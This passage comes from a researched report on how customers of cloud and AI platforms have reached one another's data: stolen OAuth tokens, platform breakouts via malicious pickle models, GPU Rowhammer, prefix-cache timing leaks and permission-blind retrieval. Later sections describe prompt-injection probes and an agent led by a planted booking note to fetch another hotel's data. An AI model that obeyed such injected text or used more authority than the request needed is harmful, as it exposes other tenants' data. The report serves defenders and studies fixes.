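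### The tokens that customers gave to Drift

A company can also grant another firm's software access to its accounts, usually through OAuth, a standard that lets software act in a customer's account without the password. The software receives an access token and often a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens later.

Drift is an AI chat agent for company websites, owned by Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of their own clients and support requests. Salesforce then trusted whoever presented a Drift token. Salesloft's *Trust Center* states that all genuine Drift traffic comes from a published list of addresses, but the intruders successfully used stolen tokens from rented servers elsewhere. At least for the customers they reached, tokens were not restricted to Drift's own machines.

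Mandiant, which investigated for Salesloft, found that the intruders already had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores source code, between March and June 2025. They copied code and added a guest user, then entered Drift's AWS environment and took customers' tokens. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account.

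Between 8 and 18 August the intruders exported data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, so the number that lost data could be lower. Each customer had its own token, but Drift held them all, so breaking into Drift had much the same effect as stealing one shared credential.

The breach was also wider than Salesloft first announced. The company had told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected. On 28 August, Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), added that the intruders had read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts through a separate Drift integration. Google now advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially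 stolen. The software company Elastic investigated although it had received no notice that it was affected. It found that its Salesforce data was untouched but that the mail integration had exposed one email account.

Salesloft says it detected the problem itself. It revoked the Salesforce tokens on 20 August, two days after the last known theft. Cloudflare (2025), which runs network and security services for websites, published an unusually detailed account of how the theft affected it as a customer. The intruders first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August, spent some days studying how the data was organised, and on 17 August exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job, though Cloudflare could still reconstruct it from other logs. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August, six days after the export.

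According to Larsen and colleagues, the intruders mainly wanted more credentials, and searched the stolen data for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens. Customers paste these into support cases when asking for help. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own customers' API tokens, which are credentials for programs. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. On 9 August, though, three days before the intruders entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, they had tried another Cloudflare customer's token, which was invalid. Cloudflare thinks the token could have come from another Drift customer.

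Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September, replaced credentials, shortened login sessions on its internal systems and stopped using personal access tokens for GitHub. Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace until further notice. Cloudflare disconnected every outside product from its Salesforce account and began replacing the secrets for those integrations weekly. Mandiant verified that Salesloft had kept its main sales application technically separate from Drift, and found only limited reconnaissance there.

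### The AI tool with "Allow All" permission

In 2026, a similar chain led to Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies. In June 2025, Context.ai, a small AI company, had released an office suite whose AI agents could act in a user's other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted the tool "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer.

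A Vercel employee gave Context.ai access to their whole Google Workspace account, and there was no check on that grant. According to Context.ai, Vercel's settings appear to have let one person approve such broad access to a company account. Vercel (2026) traces the incident to the compromise of Context.ai. Both explanations can be true, and either company could have prevented what followed.

The intruder used the stolen access to take over the employee's Google account, then the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems. These held customers' environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts, which often include database passwords and keys. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody can read it back. The intruder decrypted variables that customers had not marked as sensitive.

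Vercel has described those affected only as a limited subset of customers, and later added a small number of accounts. The Hacker News (2026) reported that someone using the name ShinyHunters was offering the stolen data for $2 million, but this does not show how much data was stolen. Vercel also warned that the theft at Context.ai may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations. While investigating, it found signs of compromise in some other customer accounts, but concluded that these compromises were unrelated and did not start on its systems.

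In March, a month before Vercel's disclosure, Context.ai noticed and blocked unauthorised access to its AWS environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut the environment down. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to malware at Context.ai in about February. Context.ai learned only in April, partly from information that Vercel provided, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. Shutting down the environment did not invalidate any stolen tokens, which Google would keep accepting until someone revoked them.

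Vercel's bulletin leaves out how the company first noticed the intruder. The company has since strengthened the defaults for environment variables and given administrators a team-wide view of them, and it declared the incident closed on 16 October. Vercel warned customers that deleting a project would not make them safe, because a stolen database password keeps working until the customer changes it at the database.

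### What the failures opened, and what intruders used

| Case | What the failure opened | Known use | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558, 2023 | Essentially any Exchange Online mailbox | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | The State Department, a customer |
| Entra ID flaw, 2025 | Probably every tenant outside the national clouds | None found | Mollema, a researcher |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Potentially every account that customers had connected to Drift | Salesforce data at hundreds of organisations, and a few mail accounts | Salesloft, the supplier |
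| Context.ai and Vercel, 2026 | Accounts that users had connected to Context.ai, then unmarked variables at Vercel | Variables of an undisclosed number of Vercel customers | Not disclosed |

The number of victims is a poor measure of how serious an identity failure was. Storm-0558 could have opened almost any mailbox but chose a few hundred, mostly belonging to people of interest to an intelligence service. The Drift intruders could reach only the accounts of one supplier's customers, but they took data from as many as they could. The Hacker News reported that investigators assessed that campaign as opportunistic. The difference in the number of victims depended more on what the intruders wanted than on how well other tenants were protected.

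The Entra ID row also doesn't show that customers are safe when researchers find the flaws. Victims can only discover flaws that somebody has used, so their cases always involve damage, while a researcher may find a flaw before or after an intruder does. The early report clearly led to a quick response. Microsoft released a fix three days after Mollema reported the flaw, whereas the Drift intruders had been in Salesloft's GitHub account since March, about five months before the company revoked the tokens.

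Whether anyone noticed an intrusion depended largely on logging. Storm-0558's tokens passed every check, but the group still had to read mail through a service that recorded each access. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA re-enacted the theft with its own tokens and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided creating those records. Customers who had paid for the log could therefore see them. With the Entra ID flaw, no log that customers could buy would have shown an intruder reading the directory. If a group as selective as Storm-0558 had found that flaw first and only read data, the State Department's staff would have had nothing to base an alert on.

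## How have customers of AI hosting platforms been able to reach one another?

The intruders in the Microsoft, Drift and Vercel cases came from outside, but a customer of an AI hosting platform already runs code inside it. Most public evidence about the boundaries between customers comes from security researchers who signed up as ordinary customers and tried to cross them.

### Why loading a model can run its owner's code

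A trained model is mostly a large collection of numbers, but a program also needs instructions for reassembling them. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores these instructions along with the data, and they can call any function the file's author chooses. The loading program makes the call while it reads the file, before it can check what kind of object comes out. A tampered file can still produce a working model, so the person using it may not notice the tampering.

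Safetensors, the main alternative to pickle on Hugging Face, stores only the numbers. Hugging Face considered banning pickle in 2024 but kept it because so many people in AI still used it. The company scans uploaded files and puts warnings on dangerous ones. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025), a malware-scanning service that works with Hugging Face, was adding tools that look for harmful instructions in pickle files.

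Warnings help people decide whether to download a model, but they did less to protect Hugging Face itself, which in early 2024 would still run a flagged model on its own machines when a user asked. Banning the pickle format would not have solved the problem everywhere either, because some platforms run customers' code whatever format the model is in. Customers of the hosting platform Replicate upload a container with their own program inside, and customers of AI Core, a service from the business-software company SAP, submit training jobs.

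### Three platforms in 2024

The cloud security company Wiz tested Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core as a customer and published the results between April and July 2024. All three companies have since fixed the flaws Wiz found.

Hugging Face's Inference API let people try a model without installing it. Wiz uploaded a private copy of a well-known model, altered to run commands, and ran it through the API. The commands ran in a pod on a Kubernetes cluster hosted at AWS. From the pod, the researchers could get the node's credentials from its metadata service, which Wiz calls a fairly common insecure default. The cluster then treated them as the node, so they could list its pods and read secrets.

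Wiz concluded that it could have reached other customers' private models, but it does not report opening any of them. Its published steps end with obtaining the secrets.

Wiz also tested Spaces, where Hugging Face hosts customers' applications and builds each one from instructions the customer supplies. The running application was well confined, but the build step could connect to an internal registry that also stored other customers' application images. The registry did not limit customers to their own images, so anyone who reached it could have read or overwritten other customers' images.

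Wiz recommended limiting how far the metadata service's replies can travel and requiring a login even for internal registries. Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues and further separated the environments where models run, but did not list the changes. It had also begun using Wiz's security products, so the two companies' accounts of the issues are not fully independent.

At Replicate, the researchers had full control of their own container but could not easily escape from it, and their pod had no Kubernetes account to misuse. But the container shared a network with a trusted helper program, which passed instructions to the model and had a logged-in connection to a central queue of customers' requests. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the researchers had no password for the queue, but they could insert their own commands into the helper's connection, and the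 queue accepted them.

Each entry in Replicate's queue held a customer's prompt, the model it was for and the address to notify about the result. The researchers diverted a request they had sent from a second account of their own, read the prompt and the answer, and showed that they could change the answer. The same access would have exposed the prompts and results of all the platform's customers.

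According to Replicate's own account, *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024), the company knew it needed to encrypt the helper's traffic but thought network isolation gave it time to do so. It had overlooked that the model and the helper shared a network. On 2 February 2024, less than 24 hours after consulting Wiz, Replicate removed the network privileges that had let model containers inspect and alter traffic. It has encrypted internal traffic from model pods since 20 February. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw.

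SAP AI Core placed the researchers' job in a pod with tight network rules, which a proxy in the same pod enforced. SAP's checks on pod settings stopped the researchers from running as the root user but allowed them to run under the proxy's user account, whose traffic was exempt from the rules.

Wiz's *SAPwned* describes many internal services behind those rules that trusted anyone who could connect. A log store exposed its own AWS keys. Six file shares held customers' code and training data, sorted by customer number, and required no login. A server that installed software on the cluster also required no login, and the researchers used it to make themselves cluster administrators. They could then read the cloud credentials customers had stored with SAP, which they confirmed by retrieving their own account's credentials.

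Wiz reported its findings to SAP on 25 January 2024, and SAP fixed the first flaw on 16 February. By 28 February the researchers had bypassed that fix using two new flaws. SAP completed its fixes on 15 May, almost four months after the first report.

| Platform | Boundary that gave way first | Identity gap that widened the damage | What the researchers reported opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Network path from a customer's pod to the node's metadata service | The cluster treated any holder of the node's credentials as the node | Secrets in the cluster |
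| Replicate | Network shared by the model and a trusted helper | The queue accepted any command on a connection where the helper had logged in | A request from their own second account |
| SAP AI Core | Network rules on the customer's pod | File shares and the installation server required no login | Lists of customers' files, and their own account's secrets |

In all three cases a network boundary failed first, and the damage spread because the services behind it did not check who was sending requests. In the formula for layered defences, a service that accepts anyone on the network has a failure probability of 1, so it adds no protection once the network boundary fails. Wiz similarly thinks that stricter internal services could have reduced the complete takeover at SAP to a minor incident.

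The studies can't show how common such weaknesses were, because Wiz chose its targets and published its successes. Failed attempts would have made less interesting reports.

### A model swapped on its way to Google

A pickle file can also run one customer's code in another customer's deployment. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a way to do this on Google's Vertex AI platform in 2026. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* traces the flaw to the software library that customers use to upload models.

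If a customer did not name a storage bucket for the upload, the library generated a predictable name from the customer's project ID and region. It checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so a stranger could have claimed the name first and received the model without any access to the customer's project.

Google's service collected the uploaded file about two and a half seconds later. In its test, Unit 42 replaced the model with a harmful pickle file within that time, and the code ran when the customer deployed what looked like their own model. The code obtained a token for a Google-managed service account with very broad access. Unit 42 used the token to open model files from other deployments and list the names of the victim's data tables.

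Those other deployments were in the same Google-managed project, in Unit 42's own test environment. The test therefore shows that one customer could get into another's deployment, but not that the token would have given access to a third customer's models.

Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March 2026. Google added a random part to the bucket name on 31 March and an ownership check on 15 April. Because the flaw was in a library on customers' machines, customers who have not updated the library may still have the old behaviour.

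### The software that connects containers to GPUs

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit needs high privileges on a host machine to give containers access to its GPUs. Many AI services rely on the toolkit, including ones that run different customers' containers on the same machine. Two flaws, one from 2024 and one from 2025, let a container take over the host.

In the 2024 flaw, the toolkit checked which files it was about to share with a container, but the container's contents could change between the check and the sharing. A specially prepared container could therefore gain access to the host's whole file system. NVIDIA fixed this in version 1.16.2. Ben-Sasson and Riancho, two Wiz researchers, had tested the flaw on live services and worked with the companies on fixes.

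On Replicate, the researchers found that the host stored a password for the central queue, which Wiz had reached earlier through the helper's connection. Replicate's first repairs had closed that route, but the password gave access to the same requests and answers. On DigitalOcean's Paperspace service, the host held Kubernetes credentials for a cluster of more than 700 nodes, with access to customers' secrets, source code and models. On both services, the escape gave the researchers access to one machine, and a credential stored there let them reach customers on other machines.

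The 2025 flaw was a confused deputy problem. When a container started, the toolkit ran a privileged helper on the host that accepted settings from the container's image. A customer who supplied the image could use those settings to make the helper run the customer's code. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. Wiz reported it to NVIDIA in May 2025 during a hacking contest, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July.

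Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments, The Hacker News (2025) reported. That figure overstates the danger to tenants, because many of those environments probably run only their owner's containers. The risk is greatest on platforms that accept images from customers they don't know. The official record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), includes a CISA assessment that lists no exploitation, but CISA made it on 18 July, one day after Wiz published, so it is little evidence of what happened later.

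Because so many providers use the toolkit, one flaw in it can weaken isolation at many companies at once. Wiz advises operators to put at least one stronger barrier between customers, such as a virtual machine. That barrier would not help if the operator had left a credential inside the virtual machine that gave access to other customers' data, as Replicate and DigitalOcean had left such credentials on their hosts.

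### Attacks through shared GPU memory

Customers whose programs run on the same GPU also share its memory, which Noor and colleagues consider a severe loss of isolation. Since 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto have shown that one program can corrupt or read another's GPU memory using Rowhammer, an attack long known from ordinary computer memory. The attacking program accesses some rows of memory cells so rapidly that neighbouring rows lose charge, flipping some of their bits.

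*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to flip bits in an NVIDIA GPU's memory with Rowhammer, an attack that repeatedly accesses nearby rows of memory. It flipped up to eight bits on an A6000, a workstation card that clouds also rent out, and used such flips to cut the accuracy of AI models by up to 80%.

The following year, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that a program could corrupt the page tables, the records that determine which memory each program may use, and then read and change everything in the GPU's memory. In tests, the program stole cryptographic keys from another process and went on to take control of the host computer.

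Both attacks worked only with error correction, which repairs flipped bits, turned off. Turning it on slows these cards by up to 10% and uses about 6% of their memory. The team found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with error correction off by default. NVIDIA recommended turning it on.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) then defeated error correction as well. With error correction off, its method caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. Error correction can repair one flipped bit in a small block of memory and detect two, but three in the same block can go unnoticed. Even after detecting two, the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the program, which can use the corrupted data in the meantime.

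With error correction on, the attack crashed an A6000 about once an hour, ending every program on the card each time. The researchers also took over the host computer. Finding a suitable bit flip took about four days, and the takeover then took less than two minutes.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the takeover worked on all four cards with error correction on. The paper demonstrates this only on the A6000. The researchers used the other three cards through a cloud provider that doesn't let customers turn error correction on.

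So far, researchers have demonstrated theft and takeover only in the laboratory, against their own programs. The GPUThor takeover also assumed a machine with a single tenant. Bit flips did occur on cloud cards, but GPUThor caused none on the cards with high-bandwidth memory that the team tested, or on newer workstation cards. High-bandwidth memory is common in data-centre GPUs. It is not known whether GPUBreach works on GPUs that NVIDIA's hardware partitioning divides into fixed parts.

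The danger to other customers also depends on what they share. A customer with a separate virtual machine and a whole GPU probably gains little by taking over that machine's operating system, since they already control it. The danger is much greater if several customers' containers run under one kernel. OSG (2026), a research-computing organisation, passed on NVIDIA's updated guidance in August and noted that GPUThor had no CVE number. Security tools that track flaws by those numbers may therefore miss it.

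Customers with separate GPUs can still share a server's main memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* that a tenant can time its own access to this memory to detect when a tenant on another GPU is using it heavily. From these timings alone, the attacker could infer whether the other tenant's model had refused a query, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.955, where guessing would score 0.5.

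Two cooperating programs could also use the delays to pass messages at 20 bits per second, enough to send a 256-bit key in about 13 seconds, but one of them must already be running on the victim's side. On a production serving system with irregular bursts of traffic, the signal was too weak to reveal anything, so the risk seems limited to steady, heavy workloads.

### Strangers inside one application

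Crossing from one customer's application to another's may now be harder than in 2024. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, tested Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, three hubs where developers publish AI applications. They ran their own commands in a private application to look for known weaknesses, such as open internal networks, exposed service-account tokens and unsafe storage connections, and found none between applications on any of the hubs.

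The researchers looked for known flaws from inside an application, so they could have missed new kinds. They also did not study a hub's other internal services, such as the one OpenAI's agents used to enter Hugging Face in July 2026.

All three hubs poorly isolated users of the same application from one another. Requests from different users can run in the same container and share its logs, and the hubs do not clear temporary files between sessions. A user who manages to run code in the application may therefore be able to read what later users submit. The hubs leave developers responsible for separating their users, who are in effect tenants.

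Many developers have not secured their applications well enough. Gu and colleagues scanned 972,546 public applications and flagged 1,442 places where a user's input might run as a command. They checked 300 by hand and confirmed 83, which suggests about 400 in total if the sample was representative. In another count, 139,475 applications, or 14%, used versions of Gradio, a toolkit for building web interfaces, with known flaws that can let outsiders run code. Using one of these versions does not prove that an application is exploitable.

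On Hugging Face, any user could read the logs of any public application without having to run code. The website showed the log button only to the application's developer, but its backend issued a token for reading the logs to anyone who requested one. The scan found 9,372 applications that logged users' input, including 5,755 that logged prompts to language models. Replicate's logs were also open, but only to someone who knew a random 26-character identifier.

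Hugging Face also let new users take the names of deleted accounts, and its application tokens stayed valid for 24 hours even if the owner deleted the application. Someone with an old token could therefore enter a new owner's private application if it had the same account and application names. Organisations' account names were often easy to guess, because about half of the organisations with applications on Hugging Face had the same account name on GitHub.

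Hugging Face has fixed several of the problems and paid the researchers $2,369 in rewards. Some platform flaws, including the open logs, were still unfixed when the paper came out.

### Gateways that run other people's tools

Companies increasingly put an AI gateway between their applications and the language models they use. The gateway forwards requests to the models and can hold credentials for several cloud services. Trend Micro's business unit TrendAI found more than 23,000 copies of one gateway, LiteLLM, exposed to the internet in 2026, according to Voice&Data. More than 3,000 had enabled the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI models use outside tools. Some of these gateways may require a login, so the number open to strangers could be much smaller.

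TrendAI found that in some deployments the tools ran under the gateway's own cloud identity. An intruder who took over a tool meant only to search one team's documents could use every permission the gateway had, including any access to other teams' or customers' data. TrendAI recommends giving each tool its own credential with only the permissions it needs. Flaws in the gateway software create the same risk. The official fix for a critical flaw in one widely used gateway did not fully remove the weakness.

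## How can one tenant's data reach another without a break-in?

The researchers who tested Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP first had to get past a network or container boundary, but data can also cross between tenants while every boundary holds and every login is genuine. An AI service checks who is asking when a request arrives, but a cache, search index or tool further inside may work without that information, or take it from a source that an outsider can influence.

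### What a fast reply gives away

A language model must process the whole prompt before it can write the first word of its answer. It reads text in fragments of about a word or less, called tokens, which are unrelated to login tokens. The intermediate results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin with the same text produce the same results up to the point where they differ. Serving software keeps these results and reuses them for the next prompt with the same beginning, a technique called prefix caching. This saves a lot of computation because applications often put the same long instructions before every question.

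Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured the time saved by caching on an A100, a data-centre GPU, with a 7-billion-parameter model. The first word of the answer appeared after 149.6 milliseconds with nothing cached, and after 32.8 milliseconds when the cache already held the first 2,119 tokens of the prompt.

If all customers share one cache, any of them can send a guess at another's prompt and time the reply. A fast reply means that someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. The customer who is guessing has logged in properly, sends only their own prompts and receives only their own answers, so no access rule has failed.

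An attacker can learn more about a prompt if they already know part of it. vLLM, a widely used serving program, compares text in blocks of 16 fragments by default, so a guess produces no signal until a whole block is right. With a vocabulary of 152,000 fragments, a block of unknown text has about 10⁸³ possibilities, so free text is impractical to guess. But many business prompts follow a template, such as a request for an account's transactions in a given month. An attacker who knows the template has to guess only the account number. An eight-digit number has 10⁸ possibilities, or perhaps 10⁴ to 10⁶ if the attacker knows the branch.

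An attacker can check a number they already have with a single request. Addagada considers this the most efficient attack, and larger blocks don't prevent it. Someone with a list of account numbers could find out which customers a bank's assistant had recently dealt with, without recovering any of the conversations' text.

Several teams have gone further and rebuilt whole prompts in the laboratory. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists an 89% success rate for the attack in an early study, *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), at about 113 requests per fragment. For PromptPeek, a later attack, it lists 95% for whole prompts, at 148 to 306 requests per fragment. These rates are hard to compare because the attackers started with different knowledge. The early attack also ran without network delays and cleared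 the cache between measurements.

Timing is noisier on real services. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found that the time difference grows with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and shrinks on faster GPUs. It nearly disappears on a busy server, because requests spend most of their time waiting in a queue. A test on the commercial service Fireworks found no clear effect of model size, so that laboratory result may not carry over to commercial services.

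### What the audits of commercial services found

A Stanford team ran the Fireworks test as part of an audit of 17 providers in September and October 2024 (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*). One account, playing the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, so an accidental match with a real customer's prompt was practically impossible. Another account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and timed the reply. The team compared 250 such timings with 250 timings of entirely new prompts. It reported caching only if a difference as large as the one it measured had less than a one in 100 million chance of arising by luck.

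Researchers found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between customers of different organisations. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that converts text into numbers for search. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models shared cached prompts only within an organisation, as both companies had documented. For most of the affected services, the victim had to send the prompt only once.

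The team could not extract an unknown prompt piece by piece, because it couldn't reliably detect one additional matching fragment and a single wrong fragment spoils every later guess. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's own guess enters the cache and makes the next reply fast whatever the victim sent. After the team reported its findings to the providers in October 2024, at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations.

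A year later, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found that a gateway between users and model providers could undo this separation. OpenRouter, one such gateway, gives its users access to many providers' models through one account. By default it logs in to each provider with its own credentials, so the provider treats all OpenRouter users as one organisation and lets them share a cache.

Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025, with 250 pairs of measurements for each arrangement. When he used the providers directly, he found no sharing between accounts. Through OpenRouter, he found some at all three:

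| Provider | Evidence of sharing between OpenRouter users | With each user's own provider credential |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | Replies listed cached text in 100% of tests | None found |
| Fireworks | Clear difference in timing | None found |
| OpenAI | Replies listed cached text in 4.8% of tests | None found |

Replies from Groq and OpenAI include a field that shows how many fragments came from the cache, so a user can read this number directly instead of inferring cache use from response times. At these two providers, the timings alone would not have revealed the sharing. An operator who hides timing differences therefore has to hide this field as well.

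Every login in this experiment was valid, and each provider's isolation worked as designed, but OpenRouter replaced the users' identities with its own credential. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see his code, but he heard nothing after granting access. The company may have changed its setup since.

### Putting the tenant into the cache key

A cache finds stored results by a key. Prefix caches commonly compute it with a hash, a function that turns any input into a short string and in practice never gives two different inputs the same one. The software hashes the first block of the prompt, then hashes each later block together with the key of the block before it:

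key₀ = H(block₀), and keyⱼ = H(keyⱼ₋₁, blockⱼ)

These keys depend on nothing but the text, so two tenants who send the same text get the same keys. The repair adds a value called a salt to the first hash. The server computes the salt from the tenant's identity and a secret of its own:

key₀ = H(salt, block₀)

Each key feeds into the next, so a single salt changes all of them. When tenant B sends exactly what tenant A sent, the software computes different keys, finds no match and processes the prompt from scratch, so B gets a slow reply whether or not A ever sent that text.

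vLLM has offered such a salt since the leak received an entry in the vulnerability catalogue, CVE-2025-46570, but operators have to switch it on. They also have to get the tenant's identity to the model server, which usually doesn't have it, and they should derive it from the verified login. A gateway would have to pass on a separate identifier for each of its users, and the provider would have to include it in the key. Addagada confirmed the leak on real hardware but tested the salt only in a simulation of 1,000 trials, where it alone accounted for the whole reduction in successful attacks.

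With separate caches, tenants no longer benefit from one another's cached text, so they wait longer for the first word. Chu and colleagues found that giving each user a separate cache increased this wait by 2.3% to 8.9% for a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8.3% to 38.9% for one with 70 billion. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found an increase of about 45% for a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load. For smaller models under heavier load, the wait grew to several times its original length.

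The Stanford team had expected separate caches to keep most of the benefit, because different users rarely send prompts that begin with the same long text. That depends on the traffic, though. In three prompt collections that Chu and colleagues examined, the share of text that users could reuse from one another ranged from 9% to 63%.

Operators can recover much of the loss by adding the salt later in the chain, at the first block that contains private text. If every tenant's prompt starts with the same public instructions, those blocks can stay shared, because a fast reply for that part reveals nothing about anyone. Addagada estimates by calculation that a prompt with 2,000 shared fragments and 119 private ones would then take 41.2 milliseconds, which keeps 93% of the benefit of full sharing. The method depends on someone correctly marking where the private text begins.

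Other designs restrict sharing only when something looks suspicious. CacheSolidarity lets a second customer reuse the cached beginning of a prompt, but blocks everyone except the original owner from reusing what follows it. This cut waiting times by up to 30% compared with separate caches, but left unprotected about 4% of the tested prompts that contained secrets. Its designers say that only full isolation is enough where security must be absolute.

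The Mirage system keeps the shared cache but delays cached answers so that they arrive as late as uncached ones. It starts doing this only after it has counted too many prompts that begin the same way but continue differently. In tests, this brought three published attacks close to random guessing, and the GPU still avoided the repeated work. But the first few guesses are not delayed, and an attacker who wants to confirm one known account number needs only one guess. For prompts with personal data in a predictable place, a separate salt for each tenant looks safer.

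A semantic cache stores finished answers and returns one whenever a new question is similar enough to an old one. A salt can't protect it, because the software compares the meanings of questions, and adding a secret to a key doesn't change those. Users may also receive an answer written for someone else's question, which is worse than a leak through response times. The operator has to give each tenant a separate index, so that searches never cover another tenant's questions.

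### Document search that ignores ownership

Many companies let a model answer questions from their own documents. Software cuts the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the prompt.

Similarity search ranks passages by how closely they match a question, regardless of who owns them. If two tenants' documents are in the same index and one tenant's budget plan is the best match for the other's question, the search returns it. A safe search returns a passage only if it is relevant enough and the user has permission to read it. Operators have to enforce permission before the passage enters the prompt, since a model may repeat anything it has been given.

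In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) of the software company Red Hat measured what happens without the second condition. They ran the test on OGX, the open-source system whose design they were proposing. The test used three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal departments), each with 100 documents, and some topics overlapped between tenants.

The experiment varied whether the search checked permissions and whether the customer's application or the server ran the agent loop, in which the model asks for a search, receives the results and continues. Each of the four combinations was tested with 300 legitimate questions, 300 cross-tenant probes (such as a finance user searching for engineering documents) and 90 prompt-injection probes. Prompt injection is text written to make a model disregard its instructions. The injection probes tried to override instructions, impersonate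 privileged roles, exploit debugging functions or manipulate the context. A probe counted as a leak if the search returned at least one passage that the user had no right to read.

| Who ran the loop | Permission check | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's application | No | 100% | 72 of 90 (80.0%) |
| Customer's application | Yes | 0% | 0 of 90 |
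| Server | No | 98% | 56 of 90 (62.2%) |
| Server | Yes | 0% | 0 of 90 |

The permission check accounts for nearly the whole difference, although 300 probes without a leak can't prove that the leak rate is zero. Without the check, ordinary questions leaked more often than the injection attempts, probably because the injection wording made the questions less similar to the documents. Attackers gained nothing from injection, because the search already returned other tenants' passages to anyone who asked. With the check, the wording of the prompt made no difference, because the search never passed the forbidden text to the model.

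Running the loop on the server should be safer than running it on the client, although the table seems to show no difference. In the client-run version, the customer's application had to choose the search that checks permissions. A faulty or tampered application could call an unchecked search instead, and would then be back at 100%. An application that fetched everything and filtered it afterwards would be weaker still, because the other tenants' passages would already have left the server. When the server runs the loop, the user decides what to ask but not how the search runs. Arceo and Narsing did not test a dishonest application, so the case for the server rests on this argument and not on their measurements.

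The check added only about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took several seconds to answer. With the check on, running the loop on the server raised the median time for a complete answer from 3.4 to 6.4 seconds. Part of that delay would be less noticeable if the server sent the answer word by word, which it did not do in the test.

Search results can be worse if a database filters out other tenants' passages only after the search. Some databases can restrict the search itself to one tenant's passages. Others find the closest passages in the whole index and then discard those of other tenants. Arceo and Narsing tested the second method on a database that fetched five times as many passages as it needed. It found all the relevant passages when the index held 100 passages, 10% when it held 1,000, and only 0.2% when it held 50,000, because other tenants' passages made up nearly all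 the passages it fetched. Nothing leaked, but such poor results may tempt an operator to loosen the filter. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that filter during the search.

The protection also depends on each document being labeled with the right owner. If someone labels a finance document as engineering's, the check will always let engineers see it.

### Agents that choose the tenant

A search answers one question, but an agent decides which tools to call and what to request from them. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) argue that this breaks a very common way of separating tenants. Their example comes from their own organisation, which runs property-management software for hotels.

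Suppose a regional manager is responsible for three hotels and is working on the first. An agent can look up bookings with a tool that takes two inputs, the hotel and the number of rows. When the agent calls the tool, the server checks that the manager is allowed to see that hotel's bookings before returning them. A competent team would build it this way for an ordinary program, because the code fixes which hotel the program asks for. An outsider who wanted another hotel's bookings would have to change the code or steal a credential.

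With an agent, the model chooses which hotel to request, and anything it has read can influence that choice, including a note that a guest attached to a booking. If the note leads the model to request the second hotel's data, the server checks the manager's rights and returns the data because the manager is allowed to see it. One successful injection can therefore expose everything the manager is entitled to see, not only data from the hotel at hand. Whether the data then leaves the company depends on what else the agent can do, such as send email.

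Baig and colleagues call such an agent a stochastic deputy, a variant of the confused deputy. It has more authority than the current request needs, it isn't guaranteed to choose correctly, and it receives instructions and data through the same channel. Engineers can write an ordinary program to check whose authority it is using. They can't rely on a model to do this, because an instruction to stay with the first hotel is only more text, and the model may follow the attacker's text instead.

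The proposed fix removes the hotel from the tool's inputs, leaving only the number of rows. The server instead reads the hotel from the user's signed login token, so even a model misled by an outsider cannot use the tool to request another hotel's data.

### Testing the repair

The team compared three versions of the tool in 373 trials with eight model configurations. One version had the hotel input and the usual check. Another had no hotel input. The last had the input, the check and a written rule telling the agent never to fetch another hotel's data. The team judged each trial from the server's records, since an agent's own account of what it did might be wrong. These are the results when the user gave a plausible reason, a comparison between properties, for wanting another hotel's figures:

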